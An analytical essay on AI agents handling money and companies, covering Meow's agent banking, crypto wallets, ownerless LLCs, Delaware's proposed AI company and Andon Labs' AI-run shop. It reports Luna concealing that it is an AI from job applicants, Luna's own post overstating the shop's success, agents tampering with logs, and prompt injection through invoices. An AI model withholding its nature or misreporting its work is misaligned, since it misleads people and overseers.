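Meow, a San Francisco start-up that offers business accounts through partner banks, had announced a similar service on 8 April 2026. According to *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), an agent could apply for an account, issue cards, pay contractors and send invoices. The customer gives a general-purpose agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, one prompt telling it to read Meow's instructions and set up an account. On 28 May, Meow's chief executive added a way to form a company in the same conversation, described in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026).

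*Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026), a demonstration by a member of Meow's team, is the clearest record of how this works. Claude asked for the type of company, the state, the name and the beneficial owner. To verify the owner, Crawford had to use a phone to give Plaid, an identity-checking service, a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie. Plaid kept these details from Claude and returned only a token confirming that the check had succeeded. Crawford calls the identity check the only step that needed a human.

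Claude then filed the company papers in Delaware, applied to the IRS for the EIN and submitted the account application when the number arrived. Grasshopper Bank holds the deposits and provides the banking services. After a compliance review, Crawford had a working account. Claude issued a virtual card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sent a test invoice to a friend who had agreed to receive it. The business had no customers yet.

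Meow's launch post lists "complete KYC", the know-your-customer identity check, among the things an agent can do, but in the demonstration the agent only arranged the check and Crawford passed it. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), written by an investor in Meow, states more exactly that the agent is not the legal account holder, because US banking law requires the holder to be a person or a verified company. Its writer also had to sign off on the verification documents before the agent could continue.

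From the outside, the result would look much like Manfred's, with a new LLC, a tax number and an insured account that software operates. Meow, though, says where the human identity comes in. Manfred may well have used the same arrangement, with Conder in Crawford's role.

The new process saves operators time. Meow's *The One-Prompt Business*, from before the May launch, describes a founder forming the company through a service such as Stripe Atlas, which charges from $500, and waiting one to two weeks for the EIN. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, says the new process takes about 15 minutes for each company. Crawford recommends that a larger business have a separate company for each agent, all owned by the operator's parent company.

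Crawford doesn't mention that the IRS issues only one EIN per responsible party per day. An operator who wanted a hundred companies in their own name would therefore need more than three months. Each bank application would also have to list the same beneficial owner, because the 25% rule covers indirect ownership through a parent company. The separate LLCs make the accounts tidier but don't hide the owner from the bank.

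### What spending limits do

By default, Meow's agents can't move money alone. They can prepare a payment, which the account holder approves in a chat, by text message or in an app such as Telegram. The holder can also let them make any or all of wire transfers, ordinary bank transfers (ACH) and card payments on their own, and can set a maximum for each payment and each day. Archetype describes settings ranging from human approval to "full agent autonomy". The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* gives the example of an online shop that raises its limits and requires fewer approvals because it makes many payments.

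These limits restrict how much an agent can lose. If someone hides instructions in an invoice and tricks the agent into paying a thief, a daily maximum of $500 limits the loss to $500 that day. A separate LLC also limits losses, since an agent with access to only one company's account can't empty the others. Crawford considers this the strongest reason for separate companies, and it is a good one for an operator with many agents.

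A spending limit doesn't check what the money is for. The $5,000 card in Crawford's demonstration could pay four times over for the hundred fraudulent accounts that a RentAHuman customer sought for about $1,200. Errands are cheap, so an agent hiring people for something harmful might never come near its limit. Requiring a person to approve each payment protects much better, provided they read the requests. Someone who approves 60 small payments a day probably won't, and if they approve them in their chat with the agent, they may have only the agent's description to go by.

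Meow's assurances about secrecy also conflict with its demonstration. In posts from April and May, Meow promised that the model never sees the account and routing numbers, the two numbers that identify a US bank account. But in the June walkthrough, the agent returned both numbers in the conversation, followed by the card number. Either the promise no longer held by June or the walkthrough is inaccurate. If the walkthrough is accurate, anyone who can trick an agent into revealing its conversation could obtain the details needed to charge the card.

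### Crypto wallets and Truth Terminal

Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid the bank, at least for a while. Any program can instantly generate a wallet's secret key and matching public address without an identity check, and whoever has the key can spend what the address holds. Identity checks begin when someone wants to exchange the crypto for ordinary money, because exchanges and banks have to verify who their customers are.

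Rentier Digital reports that Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said on 9 March 2026 that agents can't open bank accounts because they fail these checks. Coinbase had launched wallets for agents the month before. Manfred's account, opened 53 days after Armstrong's remark, would get round the problem Armstrong described only if Manfred had passed the checks without a human identity, but Rentier Digital treats the problem as solved.

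The most famous agent with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey put on X in 2024. It posted requests for money, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, an unknown person created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on the chatbot's strange statements. Truth Terminal promoted it, people sent tokens to the chatbot's wallet, and within days the wallet held more than a million dollars on paper.

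Strangers gave Truth Terminal money knowing that it was software. But Ayrey held the keys, so Truth Terminal could spend the money only with his permission, and he could have moved all of it on his own.

Even when an agent signs its own transactions, the key is usually stored on a computer the operator controls, so the operator can copy it. ClawPump, a platform for creating trading agents, gives each agent a wallet. The user sets the agent's goal and permissions and chooses the wallet that receives its returns. La Gaceta's *Jugaba al Fortnite y creó una startup* reports more than 17,500 agents and over $180 million in trading volume in the platform's first six months. That volume counts every trade, including the same money changing hands repeatedly, so it doesn't measure what the agents earned.

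Bank of Bots, a US company, went further by lending to an agent. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* describes how the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received USDC, a dollar stablecoin, in a wallet it controlled. The lender judged the agent's creditworthiness from its past transactions. The loan provides some evidence about whether an agent can borrow and repay, but the agent's human operator had completed the identity check, so the lender still had a person to pursue.

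HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* is a tutorial on using Amazon's payment service for agents with the agent program OpenClaw. Here too, a person sets up the wallet and a limited payment session before the agent can buy anything. The tutorial's payments are on a test network, where the coins have no value.

If an agent paid a worker in crypto, as RentAHuman's first payment system allowed in principle, the worker would face the identity check when turning the payment into ordinary money. The exchange would know who had done the errand but not who had ordered it. Companies that issue dollar stablecoins, such as Circle, the issuer of USDC, can also freeze tokens at a particular address. The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, treats these issuers as financial institutions with duties to prevent money laundering.

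### Borrowing someone's name

A money mule hands over an existing bank account or opens a new one for someone else to use, more often a human fraudster than an AI agent. The mule passes the bank's identity checks because the documents and face are genuine, but those checks can't show who will control the account later.

Meow has reduced the human part of opening a company account to a few questions and a few minutes with a phone. An agent could hire someone to do just that part, since job platforms sell short tasks for strangers, and one RentAHuman customer offered $150 for each verified financial account. There is no public evidence that an agent devised that offer or that anyone has used Meow in this way. But when a person has fewer steps to complete, they need to understand less about what they are signing.

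Mules have disadvantages for an agent too. The account is legally the mule's, so the mule can withdraw the money, and an agent could hardly sue to get it back. If the bank notices payments that are unusual for the customer, it can freeze the account and may refuse to open new ones for that person. Mules who knew what they were doing may face charges of fraud or money laundering, and some are prosecuted even though they earned little.

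With forged identity documents, an agent would not need a willing person to open an account. FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to alter or create identity documents and photographs, and that some had used these to open accounts. This is clearly a risk, but the cases FinCEN described again involved people using AI rather than agents acting for themselves.

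### How banks, card networks and regulators treat agents

Payment companies have spent 2025 and 2026 preparing for agents that act for identifiable customers. Mastercard and Visa announced programmes in April 2025. Mastercard registers agents and issues a digital token that links a cardholder's card to a particular agent, so the bank can tell when the agent is buying. Visa later added a way for shops to distinguish approved agents from other automated traffic. Google published a protocol in September 2025 in which the customer signs a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy. These systems make it easier to prove that an agent had permission, but none gives an agent standing as a customer without a person or company behind it.

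Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a program pay a website directly from a crypto wallet, without a card or an account with the seller. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* cites more than $600 million in x402 payments and nearly 500,000 active AI wallets by early 2026. One operator can run many wallets, so the wallet count isn't a count of separate agents, let alone independent ones.

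Banks may soon have to settle many disputes about what an agent was allowed to do. The software company SAS expects "a surge in disputes triggered by autonomous AI agents", and its analysts give the hypothetical example of an agent buying a $900 toaster that nobody approved. US law gives consumers some protection against unauthorised electronic transfers. But if a customer gives another person access to the account, payments by that person generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. It remains unsettled whether software counts as such a person.

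Business accounts like Meow's fall outside that consumer protection. If the bank and the company have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company usually bears the loss from a wire transfer it never wanted. An owner who turns off approvals therefore takes on most of the risk that the agent makes a mistake or that somebody tricks it.

Agents that do what their owners want also pose a problem for regulators. An agent could search for the best interest rate and move a customer's savings to another bank overnight. If thousands did so at once, a weak bank could lose its deposits quickly. US rules restrict how banks take deposits placed through brokers, who tend to move money in this way, but the rules apply to the banks, not to the brokers or depositors. A bank may not be able to tell that an agent placed the money, because the account is in the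 customer's name and the login is genuine.

US bank regulators have not created a customer category for software, and Archetype doesn't expect the Federal Reserve to recognise agents as financial actors soon. Delaware's Secretary of State wants to go further than the banks, and co-wrote a proposal, published in July 2026, for an "artificial intelligence company" that would give an autonomous system its own legal identity (Fortune, 2026). But legislators in Ohio, Conder's state, have been working on a bill to prohibit legal personhood for AI.

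## Companies with no human owner

Manfred's company very probably has a human owner, because the IRS and the bank both need a person who is responsible for it. Since 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that some American companies can exist without a human owner. If Bayern is right, an agent could own property and hire people through a company that has no owner.

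A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and companies are legal persons, but software is only property. Bayern proposes putting a program in charge of a company, so that the program gets the practical use of the company's legal personality without new legislation.

### Bayern's four steps

The owners of an LLC are called its members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the construction in four steps:

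1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware, and any intellectual property that would restrict its use, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left.

After the founder leaves, the company stays on the state's register and keeps its property. If the program decides to buy a van, the operating agreement makes that the company's decision, and the company owns the van. One of Bayern's early examples was a vending machine business whose software pays people in Bitcoin to install and stock the machines, after checking that they have done the work. Such a program can be simple, but it needs a way to get a lawyer if somebody sues, because a company that never answers a lawsuit can lose by default.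 Bayern suggests the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

### Can a company outlive its last member?

Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has no members. New York gives the last member's representative 180 days to continue the company with a new member, and the uniform act that many states have copied allows 90 days. Legislators had ordinary events in mind, such as the death of a sole owner, but the same rules would seem to dissolve Bayern's company within months. Bayern replies that these periods are only defaults, and that the founder can set a very long one in the operating agreement before withdrawing.

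The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed this reading in a series of blog posts in 2017 and an article in the Nevada Law Journal in 2019. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer argued that a company with no members stops being an LLC. Scherer also pointed out that the statutes leave management to members or managers, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her". Bayern takes the real objection to be that judges would find the result too absurd to allow, even if the wording permits it.

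Bayern argues that New York's definition can't end an LLC the moment its last member leaves, because the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires" and another section of the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time with no members. He also cites Virginia's statute, which provides for LLCs that have no members when they begin. And he argues that "him or her" can hardly mean that every manager must be human, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

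Bayern has the stronger argument about the wording. Scherer may still be right about how judges would rule, because an operating agreement that allowed a thousand years to find a new member would make the dissolution rule pointless. No court is known to have ruled on such a company.

Bayern also suggests two ways around the problem. In one, the founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company has a member, as the statute requires, and the same program can run both. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA who considers the whole idea dangerous, doubts that a company can last without members but accepts that this arrangement would work.

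The other way is to keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a token sum to become members of a company whose operating agreement can be changed only if 990 of them agree. For another small payment, 20 of them promise always to vote no. That leaves at most 980 yes votes, so the program stays in control. The members would be an unusual kind of human surrogate, hired to lend their legal status and do nothing. A court can dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asks, but courts rarely do.

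### LoPucki's warning, premise by premise

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that companies controlled solely by a program would greatly increase the danger from AI. It gives three main reasons: anyone can form such companies cheaply and lawfully, criminals would benefit from them most, and governments, because they compete for company registrations, could not get rid of them.

LoPucki tested part of the first premise by forming a Delaware corporation whose certificate said that it would have no board of directors and that an LLC would manage it. The state accepted the filing. Bayern had thought corporations unsuitable because their boards must consist of humans. The accepted filing is some evidence against this, though much weaker than a court judgment.

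LoPucki says that forming a company can take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, though no single state offered both. Arizona charged $70 for ordinary processing, while Delaware charged $1,000 for one-hour service. Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 400* (2026) has since proposed raising the state's maximum surcharge for same-day service from $200 to $500, and Wolters Kluwer's *Compliance update* (2026) reports higher annual taxes on LLCs there. These sums would hardly stop anyone. In 2018 the expensive part was the hardware for a program able to run a complex business. LoPucki thought that a supercomputer able to run a modified copy of IBM's Watson might cost $500,000 to $1 million. An agent that can fill in the forms to set up a company is now available through an ordinary subscription.

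Forming a company is therefore cheap, but a company that exists only on a register can't do much. Two LLCs that own each other would still have to name a person to the IRS and the bank. With no human owner, they would have to hire someone to be that person or give false information.

LoPucki's second premise is that companies without humans have their greatest advantage in crime. A program has no sympathy unless somebody has built it in, and it can't go to prison. It can also copy itself into a new company far faster than a human criminal can recruit a trustworthy partner. Bayern had argued that such companies add little, because a program can already do nearly everything with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that the collaborator is the weak point, since police can threaten that person and friends can shame them.

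A company with no human owner could suit a terrorist who wants damage and doesn't mind losing control. It suits a fraudster less well, because a founder who really gives up control can't stop the program from wasting the proceeds, and if the program sends the money back to the founder, investigators can trace it. An ordinary shell company conceals its owner and lets them keep the profits. LoPucki's examples, such as a company that matches assassins with customers, are hypothetical. Any such company would still need hosts for its software and people to run its errands. The police can threaten them, although a threat aimed at the guilty won't deter an innocent agent who knows nothing of the plan.

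LoPucki's third premise relies on company law letting a business register in one state, operate in another, and keep the first state's rules for its internal affairs. Governments earn fees from registrations, so they have a reason to make their rules attractive. If a state banned companies run by programs, a program could move its company elsewhere. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of adopting a ban, and a program with a company in every one. On average, one company would survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But governments copy one another and sign treaties, so the decisions wouldn't be independent and the real chance would probably be lower.

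Competition hasn't removed humans from company law everywhere. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States, and all of them required a company to have members or shareholders when it was formed. Six also required at least one human in some official role. The exceptions were the Cayman Islands and Ras Al Khaimah, a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. LoPucki thinks hired directors could easily satisfy most of these rules. Firms already sell the services of "nominee directors", who sign what the client tells them to and resign on request. Journalists found two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships. An AI agent that hired a nominee director would be using a human surrogate from a well-established trade.

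Events since 2018 partly support LoPucki, who thought Congress was unlikely to pass a bill requiring companies to identify the people who control them. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, less than three years later, but it has not covered American companies since the 2025 exemption. Delaware has also become more dependent on fees. Registrations brought in more than a quarter of the state's revenue in 2005, and they now bring in about a third, or more than $2 billion a year, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026).

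### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, took a friendlier view in "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", a 2023 article in Science. They argued that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They wanted to give AI agents a legal form rather than try to ban such companies, so that anyone harmed would have a definite party to sue. Even if no statute clearly prevents such a company, a court could still reject it.

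Nay has since worked with Delaware on a version of the idea. The state announced a testing programme for AI agents in July 2025 (Delaware Department of State, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban urged governors to let anyone form a company using an AI agent and stablecoins, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the programme. A committee produced a draft bill that June. In July, Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, whose department registers companies, presented the plan to the public in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026).

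The artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would be a separate legal person managed by an AI agent, with no need for directors, executives or employees. Unlike Bayern's company, it would have an owner, a single member who must keep it adequately capitalised. The member would have to pay the AIC's debts only after failing to provide enough capital or using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. The member may itself be a company, and neither Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez nor later accounts of the draft mention a rule requiring that company to have a human owner.

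AICs could operate only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with special rules. A committee including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would decide which to admit. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by a Canadian law firm, gives the most detailed account of the terms:

- The sandbox would run for 30 months, and each test generally for no more than 24.
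- The operator would have to build limits into the AI before it starts work, and the AI would have to check each planned action against them.
- The AI would keep a detailed log for others to review.
- The company would have to meet a minimum capital requirement, but not carry insurance or provide a guarantee from its parent.
- It could not run a bank, and consumer protection and criminal law would still apply.

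The AIC would also have to tell everyone it deals with that it is a test entity without the state's endorsement, when the test ends and how to complain. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) adds that an attorney would review the logs and that AICs would not do business with the general public. It isn't clear whether a stranger an AIC hired for an errand would count as part of the general public. Applicants could also ask the committee to exempt them from any Delaware regulation or licence requirement. Two people who worked on the plan told Spotlight Delaware they could not foresee which exemptions companies would want.

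The draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires a three-fifths vote in each house. In late October, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee in Washington, demanded the state's documents on the plan by 9 November. He worried that it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Meyer said that the state would wait "till the political winds die down". At that point, Delaware's AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. By the end of November the proposal had not come to a vote, and legislators were due to return in January 2027.

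### Whom the liability shield would protect

WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* repeats remarks by David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and warned of "outsourcing liability". An ordinary LLC already limits what its owner can lose, and Meow's customers already let agents run LLCs. An AIC would mainly add a manager that is not a person. Limited liability does not protect people who personally commit a wrong, so a human manager who orders something negligent can be sued. If the manager is a program, there may be no such human to sue.

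Patibanda-Sanchez says the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone. An AIC would at least give an injured party a named defendant with some money. If the damage exceeded that money, the victim or the taxpayer would bear the rest unless one of the exceptions applied. Compulsory insurance would help, and its price would give owners a reason to choose safer agents. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, expects the plan to encourage riskier models.

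The shield may also be weaker than its designers hope. Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, questions why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI, but also reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the AIC would protect owners as intended. A court might treat the decision to put a dangerous program in charge as the owner's own negligence. That would make the AIC safer for the public but much less attractive to the companies meant to use it.

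The logs are another weak point. Fasken cites recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and tampered with records, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can alter the evidence. An attorney relying on a log the agent wrote is in much the same position as an agent approving a job from the worker's own photograph. Storing the log where the agent can't change it would prevent tampering, but the agent could still write a false entry.

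Supporters argue that companies will use such agents anyway. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore them, given how many businesses register there. A small supervised trial would produce better evidence than the present guesswork. But Nay's company leads the partnership that is developing the framework for industry, and the secretary of state would help decide which companies to admit. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* also describes this conflict. Delaware paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", which is very close to what LoPucki predicted.

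Arbel (2026) proposes a different form, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. The proposal responds to the difficulty of telling which AI did something when one model can run as thousands of copies, a problem the Delaware plan largely leaves out. An A-corp would tie each action to a human owner. It would also hold the computing power and money that its AIs need. Arbel expects AIs to share control only with others that have the same goals, so each company would come to act as a single party with stable goals. Nobody has tested this prediction about how AIs would respond to incentives.

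### What a company adds, and where it still needs people

Without a company, an AI agent can't itself be anyone's employer or customer. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that American agency law, which covers acting on someone else's behalf, requires both the party giving authority and the party acting on it to be persons. If a program without a company hires a worker, the worker's contract is either with the program's operator or with nobody.

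A company gives the agent a lasting legal identity. The lease and the bank balance still belong to the same party when the operator replaces the model or the hired workers leave. LoPucki points out that a false human identity can always be discovered, and that business contacts eventually expect to meet the person. When they deal with a company, they are used to meeting whichever employee turns up, so the company can hire somebody new for every meeting. It can also sue a worker who takes the money and disappears, which an agent relying on a money mule could hardly do. Limited liability also lets an owner take risks with only the company's capital at stake.

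Besides the person named to the IRS and the bank, a company still needs humans for several jobs. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted Delaware's bill, says an AIC could file and defend lawsuits, but American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer. Landlords often ask a new business's owner to personally guarantee the rent. Two LLCs that own each other have no human owner to do this, so the agent would have to pay a larger deposit or find a person willing to be the guarantor.

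## Andon Market, a shop where an AI agent manages the staff

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, took a three-year lease on a shop in the city's Cow Hollow district because an agent cannot easily satisfy a landlord. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, put $100,000 in a bank account and told an agent called Luna to turn a profit. Luna had a debit card, an email address, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives the rent as $7,500 a month and the model behind Luna as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026 according to that report, but on 1 April according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*.

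Krook's forecast requires an agent that can act through a team of strangers for weeks. Luna has been managing people since April, so the shop is a much better test of persistence than an errand on RentAHuman. Andon Labs did much of the work, and some of its help was decisive, although it wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

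### Twenty interviews with the camera off

Luna first hired workers by the task. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone, paid them and left a review. It also hired a contractor to build furniture and shelves, and arranged rubbish collection and a security system. Not every attempt went well. RetailWire repeats an NBC News report that Luna tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan.

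Luna advertised for permanent staff on the job site Indeed. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes about 20 interviews over Google Meet, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes, with Luna's camera off. Luna turned down physics and computer science students because they had never worked in a shop. RetailWire reports that Luna did most of the talking and offered jobs to about half of the applicants. If that means half of those interviewed, roughly ten people got offers and two or three accepted.

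Andon Labs refers to two full-time employees. The New York Times found three people on the staff in April. Felix Johnson, an experienced retail worker, earned $24 an hour, and two women earned $22. None of them had health benefits. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires also said there were three employees, and that he worked part-time.

The advertisements didn't mention that the manager was an AI, and Luna told applicants only if they asked. Luna said the information "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked during the call that she couldn't see the interviewer's face, Luna replied, "You're absolutely right. I'm an AI. I have no face!" Other applicants may have finished their interviews without knowing Luna was an AI. Johnson knew by the time reporters visited.

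Luna didn't lie in that exchange, which is an improvement on GPT-4's invented vision impairment in the TaskRabbit test. But Luna withheld the fact that it was an AI until somebody asked, giving as its reason that some people would object, and applicants may not know to ask. An applicant who would refuse to work for software should be able to find out before the interview that the manager is an AI.

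The law on this is patchy. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. That wording doesn't fit a job interview well. The EU's AI Act goes further, and since August 2026 has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It probably isn't obvious when the AI is a fluent voice on a call without video.

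### Stock, sales and the missing schedule

Luna had the shop ready for its opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work, according to SFist (2026). Later in April, its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that it also kept buying candles. The New York Times reported empty front windows, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags. The founders wanted no tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone receiver and ask Luna for prices. Luna quoted $28 for a mug and $14 for some pistachios.

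By late April the shop had lost $13,000. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, the agent claimed that revenue was growing and that the shop had a book club and consignment deals with local artists.

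The latest figures are from mid-September. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), drawing on two other German outlets, reports that the shop had sales of about $20,000 in five months and had just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 left. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of its models. Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a reporter's visit that month, has "No Customers" in its headline.

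These figures probably understate the loss. If the sales went back into the account, Luna can have spent at most about $60,000. But five months' rent ($37,500) and wages for two full-time workers at the reported rates (about $40,000) would total about $77,500, not counting stock. Either the staff worked far fewer hours than "full-time" suggests or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from other funds.

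Sales of $20,000 over five months come to about $130 a day, roughly half the daily rent. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's article. That looks too low, because rent and one attendant for eight hours would use up more than $420 of it, leaving under $80 for the goods and nothing for the AI.

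### What the founders did themselves

Petersson has said that Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease. Reports of the shop's first five months add several things to that exception. Andon Labs:

- chose the goal, supplied the money and signed the lease
- obtained the permits
- became the legal employer of everyone Luna hired
- handled personnel matters, such as paying staff for shifts that Luna had cancelled
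- assigned an employee, Leah Stamm, as Luna's main human contact
- ran a second system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab to violations
- stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment rules

The handling of the permits may reflect the founders' caution more than the limits of agents. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, managed by an agent called Mona. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Mona obtained the permits for food handling and outdoor seating and set up contracts for electricity and internet. Euronews (2026) adds that Mona advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire.

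Nobody has reported a comparable way around the payroll. Fortune (2026) quotes the lab as saying that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by the words "For now." The arrangement protects the workers. It also makes the experiment easier for Luna, because people may be more willing to accept a job from unknown software when an established company guarantees their wages.

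### The first dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened but then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) says that Luna spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training but took no action on the contract. The lab then told Luna to search its memory for its own policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

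Luna was only partly responsible for the firing, because the lab noticed the problem, pointed Luna to the rule and asked a fairly leading question. Petersson thinks the agent was too passive, since a human boss would have acted much sooner. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, is more sceptical about the whole project and sees no clear purpose in the shop except to market the lab.

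Luna remained passive after moving to a newer model. In July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue". The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". AI managers can be less lenient, though. Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in the lab's tests, so an operator who cared only about profit would have a reason to choose one.

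### What permanent staff can see and repair

Luna's staff see more of the business they work for than someone hired through RentAHuman to collect one parcel. They open the door, unpack the deliveries, talk to customers and read the manager's messages every day, so they know what the shop sells and roughly how badly it is doing. The plan in Krook's bank robbery depends on each hired person knowing only one harmless piece of it. That would be much harder for an agent to arrange with people who work in the same shop for months.

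Permanent staff can also correct mistakes that would otherwise ruin the work, whereas a stranger hired only to make a delivery would make it and leave. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

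According to etailment, Luna did not reliably follow employment rules unless employees watched out for them. Relying on employees for this is risky because workers often don't know their rights or don't dare to claim them. Luna's staff can speak up fairly safely because Andon Labs guarantees their pay and reviews dismissals. Staff who depended entirely on the agent for their income might be less willing to raise problems like the eggs, or more serious ones.

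The same familiarity lets staff take advantage of a weak manager. For months, the employee who was late for 17 shifts received only warnings and extra training. A worker hired for one errand has less time to discover a manager's weakness, but also less reason to protect the business. An agent planning a long project would probably do better with a few permanent staff, if it had nothing to hide from them.

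### Who the employer is

Employment law treats the party that controls the work as the employer, largely regardless of who or what typed the instructions. Under California's wage rules, employers include anyone who controls wages, hours or working conditions "directly or indirectly, or through an agent or any other person". A company that leaves the schedule to software still controls the hours, because it chose the software and can overrule it. Andon Labs would therefore very likely have been responsible for the staff even if it had not put them on its payroll. News Anyway reports that the shop belongs to a subsidiary called Vendings and Stuff, which might count as a joint employer.

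Contract law gives much the same result. Most American states, including California, have adopted a uniform act under which a program, or "electronic agent", can form a contract that binds the person or company using it, even if no human looked at the contract. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed. An operator would probably also fail if it argued that Mona, rather than the company, had agreed to a barista's wages.

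A program's involvement doesn't excuse discrimination in hiring either. California's civil rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025, and employers must keep the systems' records for four years. If Luna had rejected applicants for their age instead of their lack of retail experience, Andon Labs would have been responsible. But the state doesn't require a human to decide whether to dismiss a worker. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

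A company with no human owners or managers could also be the employer on paper. Its staff would have a claim on whatever was in its bank account, but they couldn't use California's rule that lets workers pursue owners and managers personally for unpaid wages, because it applies only to human beings.

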